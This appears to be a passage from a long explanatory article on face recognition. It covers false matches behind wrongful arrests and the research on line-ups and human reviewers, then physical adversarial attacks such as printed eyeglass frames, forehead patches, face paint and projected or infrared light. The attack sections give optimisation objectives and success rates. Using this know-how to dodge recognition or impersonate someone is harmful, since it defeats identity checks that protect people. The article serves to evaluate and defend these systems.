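An operator searching with good photographs can discard most of the 406 wrong faces by ignoring low scores. A poor photograph lowers the culprit's score towards those of strangers, so no threshold removes most of the wrong faces and keeps most of the right ones.

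A similarity score is not a probability, so O'Connell could have learned more from the other candidates' scores than from Dillon's 93%. If the next five candidates had scored between 90% and 92%, Dillon would have been one of six similar-looking men, and at least five of them would have been innocent.

A larger gallery makes a false match more likely, as the gallery-size formula shows, and it also makes the top wrong match look more like the culprit. Argueta and colleagues measured the second effect with booking photographs and an ArcFace model, searching for eight men whose own pictures they had removed from the gallery. The average similarity score of the top face was 0.18 in a gallery of 500 photographs, 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of about 24,000. Police galleries can be more than a thousand times larger than the largest of these.

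### Line-ups built around a match

A witness who picks the same person as the software does not independently confirm the match. The software listed Dillon because he resembled the man in the pictures. Officers then added five photographs of people who, the ACLU says, resembled Dillon rather than the culprit. An innocent lookalike in such a line-up will usually look more like the culprit than the other five do, so even a witness with a fair memory may well pick him.

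Argueta and colleagues tested this effect on 104 University of Notre Dame students. Each participant studied a photograph of a "culprit", then sorted eight more by whether they showed him. After a minute's break, the participant viewed six photographs one at a time and decided whether each showed the culprit. Five always showed other men, whom the software had ranked 21st to 25th for similarity to the culprit in the gallery of 5,000. The other showed either the culprit or the top wrong match from one of the three galleries. All the men were Black, so that only the size of the gallery varied.

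| Sixth photograph | Picked it | Picked one of the other five | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Top wrong match from 500 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Top wrong match from 5,000 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Top wrong match from 24,000 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

In a real case, police know that five of the six people are innocent, so picking one of them does little harm, but picking the sixth, the suspect, can lead to an arrest. With the two smaller galleries, about one in five participants who picked anyone picked the innocent suspect, close to the one in six expected from random choice. With the largest gallery, about one in three did.

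A witness's pick is weaker evidence of guilt when the suspect came from a larger gallery. Suppose the other evidence leaves an even chance that the suspect is the culprit. Witnesses pick the culprit 55% of the time and an innocent top match from the gallery of 500 only 8% of the time, so a pick raises the chance of guilt to about 87%. If the suspect came from the gallery of 24,000, a pick raises it to only about 73%. With a gallery of tens of millions, the increase would probably be smaller still, but nobody has run that experiment.

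The 20% figure is imprecise because it comes from 21 choices in 104 viewings. The largest gallery also came from a later version of the photograph collection than the other two. The top score rose by 0.07 when the gallery grew tenfold, then by 0.16 when it grew only about fivefold, so something besides size may have contributed. For example, the later version might include pictures of a culprit filed under another identity. Those pictures would score high, and a participant who picked one would have correctly identified the culprit.

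Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weak. On a scale of 1 to 10, people who picked someone had an average confidence of 5.8 with the gallery of 500, 5.4 with 5,000 and 6.2 with 24,000. The difference between the smallest and the largest could be due to chance, and the averages include people who picked one of the five other men.

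The student participants tried to identify the culprit a minute after seeing the face, while the manager in Jacksonville Beach saw the line-up almost ten weeks after the incident. She may have known the man she was trying to identify better than the students knew their culprit, since he was a regular, but she still picked someone who says he had never been to the town.

### How well people catch the software's mistakes

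In most police procedures a person checks the software's results before anyone arranges a line-up. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (October 2026), Edakoth, Howard and colleagues tested how well such checks work. They used four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and good, passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people. For each algorithm, they chose the highest-scoring pairs of different people whom the software would match at each of three levels of strictness.

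The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs of faces, nine of different people and three of the same person, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The table shows the share of false matches that reviewers accepted as the same person.

| False match rate at which the software would match the pair | False matches that reviewers accepted |
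|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% |

The reviewers rejected most of the false matches, but they recognised only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person. At the strictest level, they accepted about 17% to 29% of false matches, depending on the algorithm. A buyer could not have predicted that difference from the algorithms' own error rates.

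Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings make human oversight harder, because the remaining false matches are between people who look very similar. Strict settings still reduce total errors. Moving from the loosest level to the strictest makes false matches about 100 times rarer. Reviewers then accept a share of them about 2.5 times as large, so about 40 times fewer get past both checks.

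Police who search without a threshold do not get this benefit. In a gallery of a million people, the highest-scoring stranger typically gets a score that only one in a million pairs of strangers would reach. Each search for someone who is not in the gallery therefore gives the reviewer a pair at least as hard as the hardest in the experiment, with no threshold to reduce the number of such pairs.

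The volunteers also had easier conditions than police. The photographs were sharp, and the researchers did not tell them what the software had decided, whereas O'Connell had already heard that Dillon was a 93% match. Training may help, but it does not make the check reliable. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which professional examiners picked the right person only about 70% of the time from the eight most similar faces in a gallery of over a million passport photographs. They also cite a 2024 study that found newer algorithms make the task harder, because the wrong faces on their lists look more like the right one.

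### Detecting that the culprit is not in the gallery

Software could also warn an investigator that the culprit is probably not in the gallery. Galleries often hold several photographs of each person, and *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) uses the extra ones to check the top match. If the match really is the person in the probe, that person's other photographs should also rank near the top. If it came from a chance resemblance, such as a similar beard, expression or shadow, the other photographs should be scattered much further down the list.

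Suppose the person in the top match has three other photographs in the gallery. The match is probably right if those photographs rank 2nd, 3rd and 5th, and probably wrong if they rank 410th, 1,900th and 7,300th. Bhatta and colleagues trained a small neural network to make this judgement from the three ranks. They searched for each person twice, once with that person's photographs in the gallery and once without, so guessing would be right half the time.

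| Probe (Black men) | Ranks, with the older FaceNet model | Ranks, with AdaFace | Score threshold, with AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking photograph | 93.5% | 97.7% | 71.4% |
| Blurred | 70.0% | 97.4% | 72.5% |
| Reduced to 28 by 28 pixels | 54.1% | 93.3% | 71.6% |

With AdaFace, the method was right on more than 93% of searches even when the probe images were tiny, but with FaceNet it was little better than guessing on tiny images. If it wrongly approved 3% of searches for people who are not in the gallery, 400 such searches would leave an investigator with 12 misleading matches instead of 400.

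The comparison with a score threshold favors the new method because Bhatta and colleagues set a very strict threshold, allowing one false match in 10,000 searches. This threshold probably rejected many correct matches too. A looser one might have done better on a test where half the people were in the gallery.

The researchers also damaged good photographs in only one way at a time, by blurring or shrinking them, whereas a phone picture of a dim screen combines several kinds of damage. They trained a separate network for each kind of damage, sex and race. Their galleries held a few thousand people rather than millions, and the method cannot assess a match when the gallery has only one photograph of the matched person.

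### The police reply

Police answer that a match is only a lead and that officers decide whom to arrest. Discussing Dillon's case, Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. Jacksonville Beach's written policy has described results as "strictly investigative leads" since 2022. After Dillon sued, the Pinellas sheriff's office said the officer had been wrong to find probable cause solely because Dillon appeared in the search results.

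O'Connell's warrant application cited both the match and the line-up, but the line-up came from the match, and the Notre Dame experiment shows how easily a person can repeat the software's mistake. The evidence that did not depend on the match pointed away from Dillon, and O'Connell left it out of the application. Jacksonville Beach's policy requires officers to make their own "identity determination" but does not specify what that involves. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably read it as permission to run a line-up and stop there.

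The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office gave a similar reply about Jalil Richardson, whom it had arrested over the sale of a stolen car. It called the software "just one tool in a large toolbox" and denied that the software had been the deciding factor. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, the software had flagged Richardson as an 85% match, and the only other step anyone has identified was a line-up for the witness and the witness's brother. Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

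Work records helped clear both men after their arrests. Dillon had offered to cooperate eight months before his arrest, and Richardson told a television station that nobody had contacted him to check whether he had even been in Florida (Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*). Officers can safely use a match as a lead if they look for evidence like this before making an arrest.

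### How many cases are known

As of June 2026, 15 people were known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The ACLU, which campaigns against police use of face recognition, counts publicly known cases in which it judges that police relied on a wrong result. Its count was at least seven in mid-2024. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up.

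Most of the people on the ACLU's list in April 2026 were Black, according to *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups. Higher false match rates for Black people may be one reason, but the list is too short to separate their effect from differences in whom police search for. The man in the McDonald's footage was white.

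Fifteen known cases is a small number compared with the number of searches, since the FACES system alone handles more than 8,000 a month. But the count is a minimum, because a case becomes public only if someone learns that police used face recognition and then tells a lawyer or a journalist, which can take years. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, was arrested at the request of Maryland police in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026.

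Defendants may also be unable to examine the search. In 2015 an analyst in Jacksonville sent officers the name of Willie Allen Lynch as the likely seller of $50 worth of crack cocaine, although the software had given the match a low confidence rating. Lynch said the match was false but could not get enough information about the system to challenge it.

### The Kentucky ruling

Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, in a case that is probably not among the ACLU's 15. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match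 Proceed* (2026).

Meredith ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from such lawsuits unless they have violated a clearly established right. Meredith saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Florence's police policy, like Jacksonville Beach's, treats a match only as a lead, according to Osorio's complaint.

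The ruling does not decide that Kilmer broke the law. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can still dispute those facts. Other federal courts may reach a different conclusion, since one trial judge's decision does not bind them.

The ruling concerns a match with no corroboration, so it does not settle cases like Dillon's, in which police can cite a line-up. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect may hold a line-up only if they also have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime.

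## Eyeglass frames printed to cause a wrong match

The false matches behind those arrests were accidental, but a person can also cause one on purpose. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) showed that printed eyeglass frames can be enough. When one of the researchers, a 41-year-old man, wore a pair with a coloured pattern, a neural network identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs.

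The frames are a wearable adversarial example, an input that someone has altered by calculation to make a model get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found earlier that changes too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. Sharif and colleagues first confirmed this for faces, defeating a recognition network in every attempt by changing the pixels of a whole face by 1.7 on average. Such faint changes would probably be lost outside a computer, because printing and scanning a pattern altered its pixels by about 23 on average. The researchers therefore made large changes in a small area, using frames that covered about 6.5% of the picture, much like ordinary thick-rimmed glasses.

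### Networks, wearers and results

Sharif and colleagues started from a public network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. They kept most of its layers and retrained the last part to recognise a short list of people. One version covered ten people (five from their laboratory and five celebrities), and the other covered 143 (three of the researchers and 140 celebrities). Both identified about 97% of test photographs correctly. For each photograph, the network gave every person on its list a probability and chose the most probable. The attack was white-box, meaning the researchers had full knowledge of each network.

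Three of the researchers wore the frames. Against each network, they tried both to dodge recognition and to impersonate a randomly chosen person on the list. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each test used 30 to 50 photographs.

| Wearer | People on the list | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
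|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| Woman, 24 | 10 | 97% | The 24-year-old man below | 88% | 75% |
| Man, 24 | 10 | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| Man, 41 | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column counts an impersonation only if the network gave the target a probability of at least 0.85 or 0.90, depending on the network's version. At these thresholds, the network still accepted about 92% of correct answers. Averaged over the six pairs, impersonation worked in 68% of photographs without a threshold and 54% with one. With the threshold, two pairs succeeded in every photograph and two others failed in every photograph.

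Sharif and colleagues suggest that a 16% success rate might be enough to get past a door that allows unlimited attempts. But both 16% success rates fell to zero with a confidence threshold, so repeated attempts would help only if the operator accepted the network's best guess no matter how uncertain it was.

The 24-year-old man could not dodge the ten-person network in any photograph until he wore larger frames, which covered 10% of the picture. He was the only person who wore glasses in that network's training photographs. The researchers suspect this made the network more likely to identify anyone in glasses as him.

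### The objective

Training adjusts a network's parameters, but the researchers kept these fixed and adjusted the colours of the frames. Because they had all the parameters, they could calculate how to change each pixel to move the network's answer towards the one they wanted. They changed the colours a little at a time.

They looked for the pattern r that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

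The variable x runs over a set of photographs of the wearer, x + r is the same photograph with the pattern on the frames, and t is the target. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight smoothness and printability.

The loss measures how far the network is from the wanted answer. If p_c is the probability that the network gives to person c, then

loss = −log [ e^(p_t) / Σ e^(p_c) ]

With ten people on the list, the loss is 1.46 when the network gives the target a probability of 1, and 2.46 when it gives someone else a probability of 1. Someone who instead wants to avoid being recognized looks for a pattern that raises the loss for their own name.

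Adding up the loss over about 30 photographs makes the pattern work when the wearer moves, because a pattern that lowers the total has to work on most of them. A pattern fitted to one photograph may fail as soon as the wearer turns their head or changes expression.

TV, or total variation, measures how sharply the colour changes between neighbouring pixels:

TV(r) = Σ √[ (r(i,j) − r(i+1,j))² + (r(i,j) − r(i,j+1))² ]

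where r(i,j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. A plain frame scores 0 and a speckled one scores high. Cameras record sharp differences between neighbouring pixels poorly, so much of a speckled pattern would be lost before it reached the network. Smooth patches of colour also look more like real glasses.

The non-printability score (NPS) is lower for colours that a printer can produce. It multiplies together each pixel's distances from a set of printable colours, then adds up the products for all the pixels. With a set of three colours, a pixel at distances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01 scores 0.002, and one at distances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 scores 0.06. A pixel therefore scores low if it is close to any one printable colour.

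### Designed patterns and ordinary frames

Ordinary glasses cover as much of the face as the specially printed ones but usually disrupt recognition much less. One explanation Sharif and colleagues cite is that each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so many small changes can add up.

Frames covering 6.5% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture change about 9,800 numbers, counting red, green and blue separately. Suppose each change can move the sum computed by one unit of the network up or down by 0.01. If the pattern is unrelated to the network, the changes mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1, which is 0.01 times the square root of 9,800. An attacker who knows the network's weights can make every change push the same way, for a total of 98. The example exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because a real network has many layers of such sums and the pattern's smoothness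 and colours are limited, but it shows how a small area can be enough to cause a wrong match.

In the 2016 experiment, nobody wore frames with an ordinary pattern as a control. The wearers had no frames on in their comparison photographs, so wearing glasses, whatever the pattern, could have caused some of the dodging. When the researchers used software to add randomly coloured glasses to photographs, several of the pictures dodged Face++, a commercial recognition service.

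As a control, the same team later used software to add frames with ordinary patterns to test photographs (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*). The frames caused a wrong answer in 8% of cases with a ten-person network and 27% with a 143-person network, both similar to the networks used in 2016. They made the network name a chosen person less than 1% of the time. Ordinary frames may therefore account for part of the dodging in 2016, but for almost none of the impersonation.

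### A network that designs the frames

The 2019 method uses a generator, a neural network that produces whole frame patterns. Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these patterns from 16,680 images based on real glasses. The team trained the generator to produce patterns that the discriminator would classify as real and that would make the face recognition network err. The examples of real glasses replaced a formula for smoothness.

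The same three researchers wore the resulting frames and moved their heads more widely than before. They attacked four networks, two with the large design used in 2016 and two with a compact design called OpenFace. The team had trained all four on extra photographs with ordinary eyeglass frames added.

The new frames dodged recognition in 97% of video images, compared with 67% for frames made by the 2016 method. Impersonation worked in 68% of images, compared with 31%. The older method had averaged 68% in its original test, so its success probably depended on the narrower head movements in that test and on networks trained on few images of people wearing glasses.

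The 68% success rate for the new method is also a favorable figure, because when an impersonation failed, the researchers tried another random target, up to four in all. An attacker who needs to pass as one particular person can't switch targets. With a strict threshold, the average success rate across the 12 tests was 37%.

The new patterns were also harder to spot than those made by the 2016 method. The team showed 301 people flat pictures of frames and asked whether each came from real glasses or an algorithm. Participants said "real" for 61% of the real patterns, 45% of the generator's worn patterns and 34% of the 2016 patterns. Fake frames pass as real more easily in a flat picture than on a face in front of a guard.

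Frames can also work for people whose photographs were not used to design them. In a simulation, the team trained generators on 100 people and picked the ten best pairs of frames. More than 90% of the remaining people could dodge recognition with at least one of the ten.

### Fixed lists and embeddings

These networks choose from a fixed list of people, so someone on the list always ranks first. To dodge recognition, a wearer only has to make one other name more probable than their own. To impersonate someone, an attacker can directly raise the probability of that person's name, but only if it is on the list.

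Most products compare embeddings instead. The wearer has to lower the similarity score with their own stored photograph below the threshold to dodge recognition, or raise the score with a victim's photograph above it to impersonate them. The attacker's objective uses this score in place of the loss. The victim does not have to appear in the training data, but the attacker needs a photograph of them.

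*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested systems that choose from a list of people and systems that compare embeddings, using software to add the attacks to photographs. The attacker knew nothing about the network or its training data. Designed frames dodged recognition by VGGFace, the network that the 2016 team had adapted, in 23% of cases when it chose from a list and 79% when it compared embeddings. For FaceNet, the rates were 13% and 54%. Stickers and masks with designed patterns also succeeded more often against systems that compared embeddings, but faint noise over the whole picture succeeded less often.

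Some of these differences may come from ordinary errors. Tong and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a successful attack, including any the system would have given without the attack. The embedding systems also used a fairly strict threshold (a false match rate of one in 1,000), which makes dodging easier.

### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker without access to a network can build a substitute and design a pattern that fools it. The pattern may also fool the real network, which researchers call transfer. Tong and colleagues measured how much it helps the attacker to know the target's training photographs or its architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers). The table shows how often designed frames prevented recognition by networks that choose from a list of 100 people.

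| Network | Attacker knows neither | Training photographs only | Architecture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| FaceNet | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 6% | 6% | 44% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 9% | 12% | 44% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |
| Average | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |

Knowing the model's architecture raised the attack's average success rate by 44 points, compared with two points for knowing the training photographs. A company that keeps its photographs secret but uses a well-known public architecture may therefore gain little protection.

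Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the difference. The attacker without the training photographs still used other pictures of the same 100 people, and so knew who was on the list. Tong and colleagues also made their list-based networks by retraining public models, so a substitute with the right architecture probably started from the same weights as its target. This would make patterns transfer more easily than between networks that two companies had trained separately.

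Transfer also depends on direction. In the 2019 experiment, worn frames that had dodged the large networks also dodged the OpenFace networks in 44% to 52% of images, but frames that had dodged the OpenFace networks dodged the large ones in only 20% to 28%. The OpenFace networks were easier to mislead anyway, since ordinary frames dodged them in 14% to 22% of cases even after the extra training.

### Forehead patches and face paint

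Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a grey forehead patch without using any network's internal details. Their program submitted thousands of altered photographs to an ArcFace model and kept the changes that most reduced the similarity score. They then tested the finished patch, along with two controls, on models they had not used to design it. The table shows how often each covering, digitally added to photographs, made the system miss a match.

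| Forehead covering | ArcFace (used in the design) | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2% | 16% | 29% |
| Another person's forehead | 6% | 68% | 58% |
| Designed patch | 81% | 86% | 99% |

The patch fooled the unfamiliar models more often than the one it was designed for. In the controls, FaceNet failed on two thirds of faces with somebody else's forehead, so the designed pattern raised its failure rate by only 18 percentage points, compared with 75 for ArcFace. A high transfer rate may therefore mean that the second model fails easily when the face is changed in any way.

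Ten people also wore the patch on video, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of images and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Kaznacheev and colleagues report no test in which people wore the plain rectangle or the borrowed forehead, so it is unclear how much of FaceNet's failure the pattern caused.

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (*Adversarial Camouflage*, 2026) tested face paint as protection against mass surveillance, with funding from the Luxembourg Army. They looked for stripes and chevrons that would work on any face and evaluated them on ten face recognition networks. They first used an image generator to paint the patterns onto photographs. With the best pattern, the networks matched only 26% of the pairs of images that showed the same person.

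Real paint worked much less well than simulated paint. The team photographed 20 people with and without it, in five poses and at two distances. The networks recognised 99.5% of pairs without paint, 95% with a random pattern and 80% with the designed pattern that had done best in the simulation. The designed pattern lowered recognition by about 15 points more than the random one, a much smaller gap than in the simulation.

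The results also varied widely by network. Two versions of FaceNet recognised only 49% and 55% of the painted faces. A large ArcFace-style network recognised 95%, and three transformers, a newer type of network, recognised 91% to 94%. The team had designed the pattern against one of these transformers, which still recognised at least 91% of the painted faces.

### Training and detection as defences

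Training on faces with ordinary glasses is the simplest defence. In the 2019 study, this cut dodging with ordinary frames from 27% to 5% for the large 143-person network, which still identified 98% of normal photographs correctly. But dodging with frames designed for the attack still succeeded against that network in 98% to 100% of images.

Sharif and colleagues also trained a separate network to detect attacked photographs. It made no mistakes on the kind of attack it had trained on. They then designed frames, in a simulation, to fool both the detector and the recognition network. Dodging still succeeded every time, and impersonation succeeded in at least 90% of attempts. A detector's score on known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work against attackers who know about it.

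Adversarial training adds attacked photographs, labelled with the correct names, to the training set. One version prepares a network for objects on the face by covering part of the face in each training photograph with a rectangle that contains a pattern designed to cause errors. Tong and colleagues retrained their five networks in this way. Afterwards, VGGFace recognised more than 70% of faces with designed frames or stickers, up from 1% or 2%.

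That protection did not extend to other objects. Masks with a designed colour grid still defeated four of the five retrained networks more than 70% of the time. The exception was FaceNet, where the success rate of mask attacks fell from 100% to 24%, but it remained much weaker against frames and stickers. The comparison covers only attacked photographs, so it does not show how much retraining reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

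*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held that year that measured accuracy with and without attacks. In one part, entrants built recognition systems meant to keep working under attack, and in the other they built attack detectors. The organisers altered the digital images directly and designed their optimised attacks against an ArcFace model that was not in the competition. Three of the four kinds of attack in the final test were new to the entrants.

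The table gives results for three of the recognition systems. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, and guessing would give 50%.

| Defence | Equal error rate, clean photographs | Equal error rate, attacked photographs | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring each picture before recognition (winner) | 4.1% | 25.9% | 30.8% |
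| Repairing each picture with another network | 12.9% | 34.4% | 35.4% |
| Adversarial training | 39.2% | 49.6% | 52.5% |

The system with adversarial training did little better than guessing, even on clean photographs. Its equal error rate was already so high that two of the attack methods barely changed it, leaving it between 39% and 42%. These figures do not show how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean photographs, because the entries used different networks and training data. Measuring that fairly would require training one network with and without attacked images and comparing the two versions on clean photographs. Tremoço and colleagues do say, however, that many defences reduce accuracy on clean images.

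Blurring was effective against attacks that rely on fine calculated detail. Against the winner, one such attack succeeded in only 6% of impersonation attempts and 14% of dodging attempts. But when the organisers simply drew a grid of black lines over the face, the winner failed to recognise the person 71% of the time. No one had tuned the grid to any network, so the failure resembles the unintended errors that masks and other coverings cause.

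The best detector missed 0.2% of attacked images but wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean ones. Another missed 8.7% and wrongly flagged 0.4%. Suppose a system receives 100,000 photographs, of which 100 are attacks. The first detector would catch nearly all 100 attacks but also stop about 3,470 honest users. The second would catch 91 attacks and stop about 430 honest users. When attacks are rare, an operator might reasonably prefer the second detector because it stops far fewer honest users.

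### Do the attacks work on systems in use?

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers published between 2016 and 2024. It lists 26 as laboratory studies and only four as tests of complete systems, such as phones and payment apps. In a typical laboratory study, researchers photograph the wearer under controlled conditions and submit the pictures to a model.

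Success rates would probably be lower elsewhere. An attacker rarely knows the architecture of a commercial product, and in simulations by Tong and colleagues, the average success of designed frames fell from 99% to 11% when the attacker had no inside knowledge. Real face paint was also much less effective than simulated paint. A street camera sees faces in changing light and at changing distances, conditions that the 2016 experiment deliberately avoided. In 2019, frames designed without allowing for changes in light dodged recognition in 40% of one wearer's images, compared with 88% for frames that allowed for them.

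Even so, some attacks succeed. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face recognition camera without knowing how it worked. Volunteers held a phone near the mouth, displaying a pattern that the team had designed against three public models. The better of two versions stopped the camera from identifying the person correctly in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three older methods. The team says that a black, white or randomly patterned screen did not have this effect. The 56% figure comes from 70 of 125 trials (five volunteers, five patterns each and five trials per pattern), all on a single model of camera.

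Several people in the face-paint study also reported that their phones would not unlock while they wore the designed patterns. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phone makers set strict thresholds, so a modest drop in the similarity score is enough to prevent a match. The reports are anecdotal, with no count of failures.

Both of these examples were dodging attacks, which can help someone being searched for on camera avoid identification but can't unlock a door or a phone. Borsukiewicz and colleagues expect paint to work better against searches of very large galleries, which need stricter thresholds. They concede that covering the face is usually a simpler and more reliable way to hide. Patterned glasses have the advantage that the wearer can plausibly deny trying to deceive.

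Impersonation is the greater danger for locks and payments, though there is less evidence that it works on commercial systems. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues set up Face++ to recognise ten people and tried four impersonations, seeing only the service's three most probable names and their scores. All four succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 attempts each. But the researchers added the glasses with software rather than wearing them, and there were only ten possible names.

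*A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) provides a set of attacked photographs, including some with altered accessories, chosen because they mislead many different models. Operators can run them through a closed product without knowing its design. The images bypass the camera, so this tests only the recognition software. To test the whole system, operators would still need people wearing real objects.

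## Projected light and camera interference as attacks

An attacker can also mislead face recognition without a printed pattern by shining light on the face, placing a reflection in front of it, or disturbing the camera. A real face is still in front of the camera, so safeguards built to catch photographs and masks may not help.

### A projector aimed at the face

Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, projected coloured patterns onto the faces of 50 volunteers in a room with fixed lighting. Software calculated each pattern from photographs of the volunteer and the target, much as for the eyeglass frames. A webcam then filmed each volunteer for about 30 seconds as they moved their head naturally.

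The team had full knowledge of two networks, FaceNet and SphereFace, and attacked a commercial system with patterns designed for FaceNet. The thresholds gave a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000.

| Aim | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate the actor Rowan Atkinson | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Impersonate one of three other celebrities | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | not tested |
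| Impersonate one of the five most similar people in a photograph collection | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | not tested |
| Dodge recognition | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

An impersonation attempt counted as successful if any picture from the 30 seconds scored above the threshold. If the webcam took ten pictures a second, and each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of a false match, about 3% of attempts would succeed without any attack. The patterns succeeded much more often than that, but a door camera that takes only one picture would probably accept fewer impostors than the table suggests.

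The dodging results are harder to interpret. If one missed picture counted as a successful dodge, ordinary head movements could have produced some of the successes. Nguyen and colleagues also report no trials with plain or random light, so glare alone may account for part of the effect. The commercial system's 60% impersonation rate comes from 25 attempts, so the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%.

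### How light differs from a printed object

Projected light adds to the light already in the room. For each colour, the camera receives roughly

light from the face = skin reflectance × (room light + projected light)

A printed pattern can be black, but a projector can make a patch of skin look darker only by brightening the skin around it. If the projector is as strong as the room light, the brightest patches look twice as bright as the rest. In daylight 50 times stronger, the same projector makes them only 2% brighter. Nguyen and colleagues found that strong room light could overpower the pattern.

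If the attacker moves twice as far from the projector, the projected pattern doubles in width and height and becomes a quarter as bright. The pattern also stays in place when the head moves, unlike glasses. To allow for this, the team designed each pattern using an average over shifted, rotated and resized copies of the attacker's photograph. They also matched points on the face in the camera's view to the same points in the projector's.

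The researchers corrected the colours by projecting samples onto a white background and measuring how the camera recorded them. This accounts for the projector and the camera but not for how skin reflects light. Suppose the background reflects 90% of red and blue light, while someone's skin reflects 45% of red and 20% of blue. A spot meant to add 60 units of each colour would add 30 of red and about 13 of blue. The researchers sometimes adjusted the projector by hand, which could reduce the error.

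An attacker who uses projected light can switch it off, leaving nothing on the face for a guard to find. To change the target, the attacker computes a new pattern instead of making a new pair of adversarial glasses. However, people nearby can also see the pattern if the light is visible.

### Infrared light

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Invisible Mask*, had already avoided this problem by using infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras record as pale purple. They hid small infrared lamps in a cap and attacked FaceNet with full knowledge of the network.

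For dodging, the lamps were bright enough that the software found no face in any frame of a five-second video.

One experimenter tried to pass as four people whose photographs FaceNet already scored as fairly similar to the experimenter. Zhou and colleagues report that the experimenter could bring the scores into the range FaceNet accepts. The experimenter had up to ten minutes to adjust the lamps for each target and saw the result after each change, which an attacker would not normally be able to do with a real lock.

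The study's best-known figure, a success rate above 70%, comes from a calculation. Software searched for a pattern of spots that would make each of three attackers match people in a large photograph collection. It found one for 73% to 76% of the people who already looked most like the attacker, about 47% of a less similar group and 14% to 19% of the least similar group it tried. It skipped people who looked even less like the attacker. In Nguyen's experiment, by contrast, volunteers impersonated Atkinson about as often as they impersonated lookalikes, probably because a projector can change much more of the face than a few spots of light can.

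Zhou and colleagues tested only a few cases on a person because they estimated that the infrared on the skin was about 50% stronger than sunlight. The experimenter rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure.

### Projection in 2025

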